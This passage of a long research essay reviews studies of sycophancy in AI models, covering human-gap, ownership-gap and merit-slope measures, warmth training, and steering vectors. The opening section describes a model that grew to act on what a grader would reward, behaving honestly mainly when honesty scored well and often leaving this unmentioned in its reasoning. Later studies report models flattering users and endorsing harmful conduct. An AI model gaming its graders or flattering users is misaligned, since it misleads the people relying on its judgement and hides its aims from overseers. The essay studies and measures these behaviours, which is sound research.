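| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

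The difference measures how far the model sided with the grader. A model that followed leadership would have broken the promise more often in the second column. The late version broke it less often there, and it was honest mainly when it believed honesty would score well.

To check whether later models simply take invented documents more seriously, the researchers ran similar comparisons on coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of tasks. On average, models sided with the grader more as training progressed, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but it was least reliable for the model trained to please users, the one most like a flatterer.

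None of these experiments tested praise. The evidence for the trend comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may attend to graders in one setting and not in another. But the method could be adapted to the lunch plan. One copy of an assistant would be taught that graders reward encouragement and users want blunt criticism, and another would be taught the reverse. If the first copy praised the same plan more than the second did, its praise would be meant to please the grader, however caring it sounded.

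### How far purpose can be inferred

Even with this experiment, we would be inferring a purpose from a pattern of behavior. Nobody observed the late version of o3 wanting a high score. Its written reasoning helps, because in some cases the model openly weighed what the grader would accept. But in tests designed to reveal such thinking, Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 versions acted to suit the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts and mentioned it in only 30 to 32 percent, so someone reading only the reasoning would miss some cases. Researchers have begun to look for internal representations of graders and of praise, which may eventually help.

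The inference is still stronger than any Galanti could have drawn about Jane. Galanti could have announced on Sunday that she would never join and watched whether Jane stayed fond of her, but a disappointed friend might have looked much like a disappointed recruiter. With a model, researchers can change what it believes about its reward while keeping the task the same. Its developers' aims are also partly on record, in the signals they reward and the warnings they overrule when they release it.

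This evidence concerns the system that produces the replies, so the woman with the lunch plan cannot apply the test to the reply on her screen. The answer might not help her much anyway. An assistant that aimed only for a high score would still tell her about the delivery costs if its grader checked for them, while one built with kind intentions might call the plan brilliant.

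## Praise that does not depend on merit

Someone can test whether an assistant's praise for the lunch plan depended on the plan, even without knowing why the assistant gave it. One test is to add the delivery costs and a believable way of finding subscribers, then ask again. An honest adviser would think better of the improved version. If the assistant calls both versions brilliant, the woman can't use its praise to judge her chances. Another test is to submit the original plan as the work of a stranger who wants her to invest. An honest adviser would give the same opinion as before, because the lunches and the missing costs haven't changed. A flatterer would rate the plan lower, because the person asking no longer hopes to hear that it is good.

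Unlike honest approval, flattery changes with the listener rather than with the facts. This merit test does not require a theory of anyone's motives, but it does require some independent judgment of how good a plan is, or of who was wrong in a quarrel. Critics have focused on this requirement.

### Affection for every newcomer

The praise at Camp K seems to fail the merit test. At least a dozen people told Galanti that her dance was great, and they probably wouldn't have told another guest that hers was poor. Treating every newcomer alike is not flattery in itself, since a good host welcomes all the guests without suggesting that any of them has earned it. But the people who called Galanti's dance great were making a claim about its quality. Jane's compliment was also a claim, and not everybody can be unusually open, so if she said this to most guests, she was wrong about most of them.

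Affection would have a different fault if it depended on a guest's agreement. The accounts of the Unification Church do not establish whether the hosts' affection did. Galanti kept her doubts to herself, so she never saw how Jane would react to them. Molko was angry when he learned who his hosts were, and he once threatened to hit a member, yet he still joined. This suggests that recruiters tolerated dissent from a prospect, as patient recruiters would, but it is not evidence of how the church treated people who dissented after joining. To test whether the hosts' affection depended on agreement, researchers would need to send similar guests to the same workshop, have half of them express doubts, and record how the hosts behaved.

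Researchers can run that comparison on an assistant in an afternoon. *SyPS* (2026) treats sycophancy partly as a response to social cues, such as a user's confidence, distress or wish for validation. Real users often give such cues, so a developer who tests only one neutral wording may underestimate how much the assistant will flatter users.

### Three measures

The human gap compares a model with people who judged the same cases:

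human gap = model's approval rate − human approval rate

Suppose five users ask whether they treated a flatmate fairly. Human advisers approve of two of them and the assistant approves of four. The gap is 4/5 − 2/5, or 40 percentage points. Because this gap is an average, it can be zero even when the assistant makes mistakes, for example if it approves of two users the advisers blamed and blames the two they approved of.

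The ownership gap compares a model with itself:

ownership gap = approval when the act is the user's own − approval when it is someone else's

If an assistant approves of 70 out of 100 acts when users write "I did this", and of 45 of the same 100 acts when they write "my colleague did this", its ownership gap is 25 points. Measuring the gap doesn't require knowing which acts were acceptable, because the right answer is the same for both wordings. However, an assistant that praises everyone, present or absent, would have no ownership gap.

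The merit slope measures how much a model's praise rises with each extra point of quality. Calculating it requires independent quality ratings. In this example, caterers have scored four lunch plans out of 10.

| Plan | Caterers' rating | Honest assistant's rating | Flattering assistant's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 10 |

If q is a plan's quality and a is the assistant's rating, the slope is

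Σ(q − mean q)(a − mean a) / Σ(q − mean q)²

The slope is 18/20 = 0.9 for the honest assistant and 6/20 = 0.3 for the flattering one. The more familiar correlation coefficient barely differs between them (0.98 and 0.95), because both put the plans in roughly the right order. Yet the flattering assistant gives plan A "8 out of 10" when it deserves a 2. Anyone using the slope should also compare the averages, since an assistant could add three points to every rating without changing the slope.

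*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) comes close to this measure by counting how often a model's praise is excessive. Its experiment kept the user's text the same and added only the question "What do you think?" Excessive praise rose substantially in every model, although the effect on total praise was mixed. Since the text hadn't changed, the question must have caused the increase in excessive praise. This is a problem because people who want an honest opinion usually have to ask for one.

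### Eleven models and three kinds of case

The most prominent study to use the human gap is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They tested 11 models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven with downloadable weights. GPT-4o also judged most of the replies, deciding whether each explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

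| Cases | Number | Human approval | Average model approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community blamed | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful conduct | 6,560 | no human replies | 47% |

The Reddit posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers took the top comment as the community's verdict. In one post, a park visitor who found no trash bins had left bags of garbage hanging on a tree branch. The top comment blamed the visitor, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The human approval rate is zero because the researchers selected only posts where the community had blamed the poster.

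The harmful statements came from another advice forum and covered 20 categories, including deception, self-harm and neglect of responsibilities. One writer was thinking of copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The researchers had no human replies to these statements, but two assistants checked a sample. One thought that 85 percent of the sample described something harmful to affirm, and the other thought 97 percent did.

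The figure of 47 percent covers only replies that took an explicit side. According to an October 2025 preprint of the study, the researchers left out the other replies because human annotators could not reliably distinguish implicit approval from neutrality. For the harmful statements, this removed between 64 and 92 percent of each model's replies. GPT-5 endorsed the conduct in 57 percent of the statements on which it took a clear side, but in only about 4 percent of all the statements. The preprint's counts imply that each of the 11 models explicitly endorsed between 4 and 18 percent of all statements. The true rate of approval is probably higher, since a model can also approve of a plan by helping with it and raising no objection.

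The same exclusions affect the advice questions, where human advisers also often took no clear side. When the researchers counted every reply, most models still explicitly approved more often than people did, but two of the smaller ones did not. The gap is real for the leading models, but its size depends on how one treats replies that took no clear side.

### What the 49 percent means

According to the *Science* paper's abstract, models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". People approved 39 percent of the time, so a 49 percent relative increase, which is the literal reading, would mean that models approved about 58 percent of the time. In the preprint's counts, models approved about 87 percent of the time, which is 48 percentage points above the human rate, or a relative increase of about 123 percent. The news site The Decoder correctly reported the difference in percentage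 points, with individual models between 38 and 55 points above the human rate.

The *Science* paper itself gives 48 for the advice questions. The 49 in its abstract is probably the average of the results for the three kinds of case, which were 48, 51 and 47. If so, the 49 depends on the assumption that people would have approved of none of the harmful conduct. That is plausible, but nobody measured it.

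### Certainty, apologies and trust

The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts. In one conflict, a man announced his wife's pregnancy to relatives at his brother's house, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Reddit users had blamed the narrator in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either defended them or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or opposed them.

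The table gives the estimated effect of the approving reply compared with the critical one, in points on scales of about seven points.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
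| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these effects were statistically significant. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Three-quarters of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received approval. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling participants that the reply came from a human significantly changed their judgments of the conflict.

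In the live chats, fewer than 10 percent of the approving model's replies mentioned the other person's point of view. This may help explain the results, since a user who hears only reasons in their own favor has little cause to apologize.

These experiments are better evidence that approval influences people than that it misleads them. In the live chats, the researchers told the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Neither version's verdict depended on merit, and some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right. The imagined conflicts are more informative about whether approval misleads, because the critical replies at least followed a verdict people had reached after reading the story.

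The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference may have come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than from approval. The researchers had considered including a neutral reply but found that people often took it as approval. This is also a problem for developers, because an assistant that says nothing about who was wrong may still leave the user feeling vindicated.

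### Telling both sides that they are right

In *Social Sycophancy* (May 2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues had already proposed a broader measure, which covers other ways to spare someone's feelings besides approving of what they did. It draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people try to maintain in company. A model can protect a user's face by praising them or by avoiding anything that might challenge them. On average, the eight models tested cleared the user in 42 percent of the cases where Reddit commenters had blamed them.

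The published version of *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 models and four behaviors. When asked for advice, models validated the user's feelings in 72 percent of replies, compared with 22 percent for people. They gave indirect guidance in 84 percent (21 percent for people) and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88 percent (60 percent for people). Accepting the framing can matter more than praise. A skateboarder who had nearly been hit by a car asked how to become more fearless, and GPT-4o offered strategies without mentioning that the fear might be sensible.

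The fourth behavior is siding with whoever is asking. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit users had cleared the author and used GPT-4o to rewrite each story from the other person's side. They then asked each model for a one-word verdict on each version. On average, the models cleared the narrator both times in 48 percent of the conflicts.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated this test on newer models in May 2026. They also compared access to each model through the developer programming interface with access through the company's public website. The table combines their results with the earlier ones from *ELEPHANT*.

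| Developer | 2025 model | 2026 model, programming interface | 2026 model, website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 15% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 22% | 38% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Flash: 11% | 21% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 22% | ChatGPT-5.3: 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 65% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 82% | 43% |

A year of new releases brought no general improvement. More troublingly, three of the four models sided with both parties about twice as often on their websites, where most people use them, as through the programming interface. The fourth, DeepSeek's, did so about half as often on its website. Companies often add instructions on their websites, for example to make the conversation warmer, but Klem and Peters could not determine what caused the difference. Most researchers test models through the programming interface, so their results may understate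 how much flattery the public receives.

A model can score high on this test without being a flatterer, at least for some stories. Klem and Peters quote one in which a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a bar without making dinner. In the rewritten version, the mother describes a "much-needed night" with coworkers. Someone could fairly decide that neither of them did anything terrible. A model may also score high because it is a poor judge that is lenient toward everyone.

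The ownership gap helps to separate leniency from flattery, and figures in *ELEPHANT* allow a rough estimate of it. The researchers rewrote users' posts in the third person to try to reduce sycophancy. GPT-4o's score on the two-sided test fell only from 40 to 35 percent, and the score of the larger of two Llama models rose from 67 to 68 percent. These models appear to side with the central character of a story, whether or not that person is the user.

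The results for emotional validation were different. On posts where Reddit had blamed the poster, GPT-4o's rate of validation fell by 44 points when the user was asking about someone else's conflict instead of their own. Some of this drop is reasonable, because a person asking about someone else's conflict needs less comfort. A large gap between the two cases is therefore more suspicious for verdicts than for sympathy.

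Cheng and colleagues also looked for a cause in the data that developers use for preference training. In three collections of ratings, 38 percent of the replies that people preferred were validating, compared with 33 percent of those they rejected, and 58 percent were indirect, compared with 54 percent. These differences are small, but preference training can amplify them.

Reasoning before answering may help. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, applied the two-sided test to DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it replies, and found that the model sided with both parties less often.

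### Sycophancy as a boundary failure

*ELEPHANT* counts validation and indirectness wherever they occur, so a kind reply can raise a model's score without misleading anyone. Li and colleagues proposed their rule in May 2026 partly to correct this. They point out that developers want an assistant to have both epistemic integrity and social alignment, which means being polite, empathetic and easy to talk to. The two usually go together. Li and colleagues describe sycophancy as a boundary failure, which occurs when an assistant puts preserving the good feeling ahead of the evidence.

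One of their examples is a user who complains that an academic advisor is overreacting and asks the assistant to confirm that a paper's introduction is clear enough for a top conference. One reply mentions the introduction's strengths and suggests checking whether it explains why the problem matters. The other says that the advisor is probably too cautious and that the user needn't spend much time on revisions. Both replies are friendly and accept part of what the user said, but only the second replaces a real uncertainty with confidence. The first is better but still not ideal, because it praises an introduction that the user's message doesn't include. An honest assistant would ask to read it first.

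The rule covers false statements and omissions, as well as cases where a model builds on a doubtful assumption or drops its own view as soon as the user objects. Li and colleagues grade such failures by how badly they distort the evidence and by what is at stake. They would presumably treat undeserved praise for a lunch plan as more serious when the user intends to resign on Friday than when she is entering a student competition.

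In their 48-item pilot, Li and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The annotators agreed less on whether the user had expressed a belief or preference (0.46) than on whether a reply had damaged epistemic integrity (0.72), though the latter sounds like the hardest judgment. Requiring such a cue from the user has another drawback. Galanti had not suggested that her dance was good, so her admirers' praise might not count as sycophancy under the rule, though it was certainly flattery. The merit test handles that case better, because it requires only a judgment of the dance.

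Some researchers would consider only factual accuracy, which is easier to check, and others would let each field set its own standard. Li and colleagues reply that accuracy alone misses assumptions that go unchallenged, and that a general boundary still allows different standards of evidence in fields such as teaching and emotional support. They are right about accuracy, but one side of their boundary depends on a standard of evidence, and the boundary is only as clear as that standard. In a quarrel between flatmates, for example, people may also disagree about what the standard should be.

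### Reddit as a standard of merit

The size of the gap between AI and human replies depends on which humans were sampled. In the *Science* study, 2,988 of the 3,027 human replies to requests for advice came from Reddit, and the other 39 came from newspaper-style advice columnists. Reddit users are strangers to the person they advise, and other readers may reward them for being blunt. A friend would probably be gentler. Some of the 48-point gap may therefore reflect the harshness of the forum. The forum's verdicts also reflect largely American ideas of what people owe one another.

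The objection is more serious for the posts where Reddit had blamed the poster. The researchers set human approval at zero for these posts, so every disagreement with the top comment counts against the model. If the top comment was unfair in one case in ten, a perfectly fair model would appear to flatter users 10 percent of the time.

Cheng and her colleagues found similar results in the *Science* study when they replaced Reddit's verdicts with those of paid online workers, which makes it less likely that one forum's habits explain the gap. The two-sided test also avoids relying on Reddit's values, because a model with firm but unusual principles should still reach consistent verdicts on the same conflict. This reply is weaker if the rewritten stories add excuses or if nobody was at fault. Of the three measures, the ownership gap is the safest from objections about Reddit's values, because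 it needs no human verdict.

The language model that judges the replies is a separate source of error. For *ELEPHANT*, three trained annotators agreed well with the judge. Klem and Peters found much weaker agreement when they used the same judge on newer models. It marked 53 percent of a sample of replies as accepting the user's framing, while two human annotators marked 31 and 36 percent. Klem and Peters's comparison of verdicts on the two sides of a conflict avoids this problem, because the answers are single words that a program can count.

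### Comfort and reflexive criticism

Kindness often has nothing to do with merit. An assistant that tells a man whose wife has just died "I'm so sorry, of course you miss her" has not claimed that he did anything well. The merit test should apply only to replies that make such a claim, explicitly or implicitly. Cheng and colleagues accept that validation can be appropriate, which is one reason to read replies more closely when the rate of validation is high, rather than treat the rate as proof of flattery.

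A comforting statement can still do harm when someone is grieving. Suppose the widower says he should have taken his wife to a doctor sooner. "There was nothing you could have done" is a factual claim, and it may be false. "You didn't know then what you know now" comforts him without inventing a medical opinion. The distinction would matter more if he brought it up because his daughter had developed the same symptoms.

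Developers could also overcorrect. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating and to reduce the other behaviors, the models stopped protecting users' feelings even where it was appropriate. Adding the words "when it is appropriate to do so" did not improve their judgment. With that wording, GPT-4o still validated users' feelings far more often than people did, but it accepted the framing of advice questions 58 percentage points less often than they did.

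Such an overcorrection would score well on some of the measures. A model that blamed the narrator in both versions of every conflict would score zero on the two-sided test, the best possible result, even though its verdicts did not depend on what happened. Researchers could catch this by also reporting how often a model blames both sides. The human gap would turn negative, which is a warning, but only the merit slope gives indiscriminate harshness and indiscriminate praise the same score. An assistant that rated all four lunch plans 2 out of 10 would have a slope of zero, as would one that rated them all 10.

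## Whether warmth and flattery can be separated

A person can easily write the warm, accurate reply to the lunch plan, but developers need a model that writes such replies reliably. Reducing flattery can have side effects, as Cheng and colleagues found when they told models to validate users less. If every cut in flattery made an assistant colder, telling warmth from flattery would be of little practical use, because developers would still have to choose between an honest assistant that lonely people avoid and a pleasant one that misleads them.

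### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, made models warmer and measured what else changed. They had GPT-4o rewrite every ChatGPT reply in 1,617 conversations with people to sound warmer. The instructions, published in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to keep every fact while adding empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. They then trained GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two Llama models (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) on the rewritten replies.

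The models answered questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4 and 35 percent wrong, depending on the test. The table shows how many more errors the warm versions made. The estimates come from separate analyses, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
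|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions, because the average increase for plain questions is 7.4 points. The warm models did worst with the people a kind friend would least want to contradict, and the woman with the lunch plan would be one of them. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study (2026), most models reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and discuss how fascinating it is.

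Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

The most important check used the same conversations with replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The team trained Qwen-32b, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on these cold replies. Depending on the model and condition, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. Further training on these conversations was therefore not enough to cause the warm models' extra errors. But the cold replies differed from the warm ones in more than warmth, as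 Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge, and training on direct replies might itself prevent errors. Instructing the original models to be warm had an effect similar to warmth training, but weaker and less consistent.

### A rebuttal from smaller models

The experiment with cold replies did not include a model trained on the same conversations with the replies left unchanged. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison is necessary because any extra training can make a model worse at tasks unlike its new data. They rebuilt the dataset with about ten times as many conversations and used it to train small versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three models, calculated from the paper's published scores.

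| Test | Trained on unedited replies | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Trivia | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medical questions | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Warm training did no more damage than ordinary training on the same conversations. This is a serious objection to blaming warmth for the loss of accuracy in small models, but it is less persuasive for large ones. Cold training did little harm to the three large models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, and a tenfold larger dataset may cause more forgetting. Neither team trained a large model on the unedited replies.

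The rebuttal also provides little evidence about sycophancy. Before any training, the three small models gave the sycophantic answer more than 93 percent of the time on a test of agreement with users' opinions, so warmth could hardly increase that rate.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. One version of the data was warm throughout, while the other was direct on mathematics, logic and law, firm where a user might press for agreement, professional on medicine and safety, and warm only for emotional support. Neither version changed trivia scores by more than four points. The table shows the results of an honesty test, which measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure.

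| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Uniform warmth made all three models less honest, which fits poorly with the paper's title. The honesty test has only 125 questions and its results are volatile, since Qwen's score had roughly doubled after the first experiment, whether its training replies were warm or unedited. The drop in all three models still deserves attention, as does a preliminary run in which the team rewarded a small model directly for empathy and its honesty and factual recall declined.

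The two teams also disagree about emotional users. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. All six versions of Llama and DeepSeek tested became more honest, but five of the six got worse at medical reasoning. The original Llama sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering their medical questions.

Matching tone to subject is a practical way to limit the damage, but it puts warmth and correction in different conversations. A reply to the lunch plan needs both. A model that had learned to be firm about business and warm about loneliness might treat the woman's message as only about business or only about loneliness.

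### Which kinds of sycophancy people like

Even if a model can combine warmth with honesty, users might not perceive the result as warm. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) studied how people perceive an agreeable chatbot when there is no right answer to check. In three studies, 877 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The researchers tried out 30 statements in the first study, reduced them to eight in three facets in the second, and confirmed this structure with new participants and conversations in the third. In a fourth study, three language models applied the scale to 838 conversations and easily distinguished chatbots instructed to flatter the user from those instructed to challenge the user.

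People who agreed with one of the eight statements also tended to agree with the others. The scale's internal consistency, which approaches 1 as this tendency gets stronger, was 0.86 in the second study and 0.83 in the third. These figures are for the whole scale rather than each facet. The table shows how strongly each facet correlated with other ratings of the chatbot in those two studies.

| Facet | Example of a statement | Empathy | Trust | Wish to use it |
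|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | It supported the user's viewpoint | 0.34, 0.34 | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | It showed excessive flattery | 0.09, −0.06 | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 |
| Excitement | It appeared excited to engage | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 |

People liked excitement, disliked obsequiousness and were roughly neutral about agreement. Overall sycophancy scores correlated with perceived empathy at 0.32 and 0.24. Rehani and colleagues suggest that the warmth people want from AI may be what makes it sycophantic.

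Their own results are more hopeful. Excessive flattery had no significant correlation with perceived empathy in either study. Much of the overall correlation comes from excitement, which is close to warmth as defined here and is a doubtful sign of sycophancy. On a five-point scale in the second study, the flattering chatbots scored only 0.4 points higher than the challenging ones on excitement, but about 1.7 points higher on each of the other facets. If a scale counts excitement as sycophancy, the chatbots it rates as sycophantic will seem warm partly by definition.

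The correlation between agreement and empathy is harder to dismiss. But the scale measures agreement regardless of whether the user is right, so some of the chatbots that people found empathetic may have agreed because the user was right. The raters were also reading strangers' conversations, and a reader may notice flattery that the person being flattered would enjoy, as Galanti enjoyed the praise for her dance.

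In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) varied how much an AI's reply validated the user. About 1,000 people read accounts of conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by a reply at one of five levels. Critical replies questioned the user's view, and neutral ones took no side. Affirmative replies were polite, supportive and mildly warm. Sycophantic replies sided with the user and praised them, and hyper-sycophantic ones glorified their view.

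Participants saw more sycophancy at higher levels, with an especially clear jump between affirmative and sycophantic replies. Trust and perceived competence peaked at the neutral or affirmative level and then fell. Perceived warmth was lowest for critical replies and highest for affirmative ones, and in most conditions it dropped at the two sycophantic levels. In most conflicts, a developer could make the assistant seem warmer by removing the most extravagant praise.

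Conflicts in personal relationships were the exception, with perceived warmth rising again at the highest level, perhaps because people took total support as a sign of care. When Yu and Rau had ten current models reply to 20 real conflicts, the models themselves rated the replies to personal conflicts as more sycophantic than those to work conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the lowest sycophancy scores, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 received the highest. The researchers did not measure how warm the replies seemed, so it is unclear whether the least sycophantic model was also the coldest.

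Tone and content changed together across the five levels. The critical replies had a corrective, challenging tone, and no level combined real warmth with real criticism, so participants never judged a reply quite like the warm, accurate one to the lunch plan. Their low ratings for critical replies may therefore reflect the tone more than the disagreement.

### Directions for praise, agreement and warmth

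Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it represents these traits separately. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and updates them layer by layer before it chooses the next word. To find a direction for praise, researchers average the numbers for replies with praise and for similar replies without it, then subtract one average from the other.

Suppose a model's internal state consisted of only two numbers. If replies with praise averaged (4, 1) and replies without it averaged (1, 1), the direction for praise would be the difference, (3, 0). If the direction for agreeing with false claims were (0, 3), the two directions would be perpendicular. Researchers could then steer the model by adding some of the praise direction to its numbers as it writes, and expect more praise but no more agreement with false claims. But if warm replies differed from neutral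 ones by (2, 2), steering toward warmth would increase both.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues used this method on arithmetic and simple factual questions that the models already answered correctly. A user might say that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model might agree or disagree, and might add "You are brilliant". They measured overlap between directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the early layers of the model Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with true claims and with false claims were almost identical, at 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, although the two kinds of agreement can look the same in a reply. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both.

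Steering showed that these differences affect behavior. The table gives, in percentage points, the average change in the intended behavior, followed by the largest average change in either of the other two behaviors.

| Direction steered | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false claims | 16.6, 1.0 | 7.1, 0.6 |
| Agreement with true claims | 8.7, 0.4 | 7.6, 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3, 0.4 | 38.8, 7.9 |

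A developer could therefore make a model less willing to endorse errors without making it contradict users who are right. But the model might still praise users excessively. For example, it might stop falsely agreeing about the delivery costs but still call the woman a born founder.

Earlier work often treated sycophancy as one trait. Anthropic's persona vectors method, which Vennemeyer and colleagues discuss, automatically finds directions for character traits such as sycophancy, so that developers can monitor and adjust those traits. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made persona vectors reduce sycophancy about as well as directions built for that purpose. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a single direction can work even if sycophancy has several parts, because it overlaps with each of them. However, it may also affect behavior developers want to keep. In *Dual-Stance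 Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a direction meant to capture sycophancy instead captured agreement in general, and steering against it under neutral wording reduced agreement with correct statements by 30 percent.

The separate direction for praise has limited use because Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test warmth or distinguish deserved from undeserved praise. Steering against it could remove a compliment that the woman's menu deserved.

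Other researchers have tested warmth, with mixed results. *The Geometry of Yes* followed up a finding that suppressing positive emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. The experiment used stories about different emotions to find directions for those emotions in Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B. Steering toward happiness, love and pride made both models warmer and more sycophantic. Steering toward approval-seeking and people-pleasing also increased sycophancy, from about 20 to 80 percent of replies in Qwen and from about 17 to 62 percent in Gemma.

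The experimenters then took the people-pleasing direction and removed the part it shared with positive emotion. In the two-number example, this is like removing the praise direction from (2, 2), which leaves (0, 2). What remained no longer increased sycophancy, and the replies stayed warm. The post presents this as a possible way to reduce sycophancy without making replies harsh, but in Qwen the rate fell only from a baseline of about 20 percent to about 18. With 100 prompts, that is a difference of about two replies. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the method reduces sycophancy than it is against the idea that people-pleasing explains sycophancy.

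*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) had less success separating the two. Steering against sycophancy made the model less warm, even after the researchers made the sycophancy and warmth directions perpendicular and steered toward warmth at the same time. They found that the model's representations of high sycophancy and low warmth still overlapped, which made warm, unsycophantic replies hard to produce.

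How closely such traits overlap depends on the model. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the directions for warmth and for compliance with harmful requests were close together in Llama-3.1-8B but not in Mistral or Qwen. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that the directions for sycophancy about facts and about opinions were closely aligned in a Gemma model, with a similarity of 0.84, but much less so in a Llama model.

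A cheerful mood isn't the same as sycophancy either. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) steered a model toward more negative emotion, which reduced its sycophancy on political questions from 78 to 47 percent. But on questions from a survey of language researchers, steering toward either positive or negative emotion reduced sycophancy. Changing how calm or excited the model was had more consistent effects.

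### Linked by nature or by training

This evidence can be read as showing that warmth and flattery are inseparable. People tell white lies and soften hard truths to protect their relationships, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, and models learn from what people write. Disagreement may also feel cold even when it is gentle. On this reading, developers can choose how much honesty to give up for warmth, but they can't make a model warm without giving up some.

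The other reading is that warmth and flattery could be separated, but current data and training methods link them. Ibrahim and colleagues' training data supports this reading. GPT-4o wrote thousands of warm replies under instructions to preserve the facts, and a check of 50 found that it had generally done so. It could do this because it was working from existing answers. The models trained on these replies did not learn their errors by copying false statements, so they had probably already learned to associate a caring tone with deferring to the user. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this association comes from human conversations in which kindness and honesty conflict, and from preference training in which raters reward warmth over correctness.

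The second reading, that warmth does not require flattery, fits the evidence better. If warmth did require it, the overlap between such traits should not vary so much from one model to another, and changing the tone of the training examples should not have affected honesty so much. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, a model agreed sycophantically 93 percent of the time when the prompt was casual, 5 percent when it was neutral and 2 percent when it addressed the model as an expert. Sycophancy that depends so heavily on the prompt is unlikely to be an unavoidable part of being friendly.

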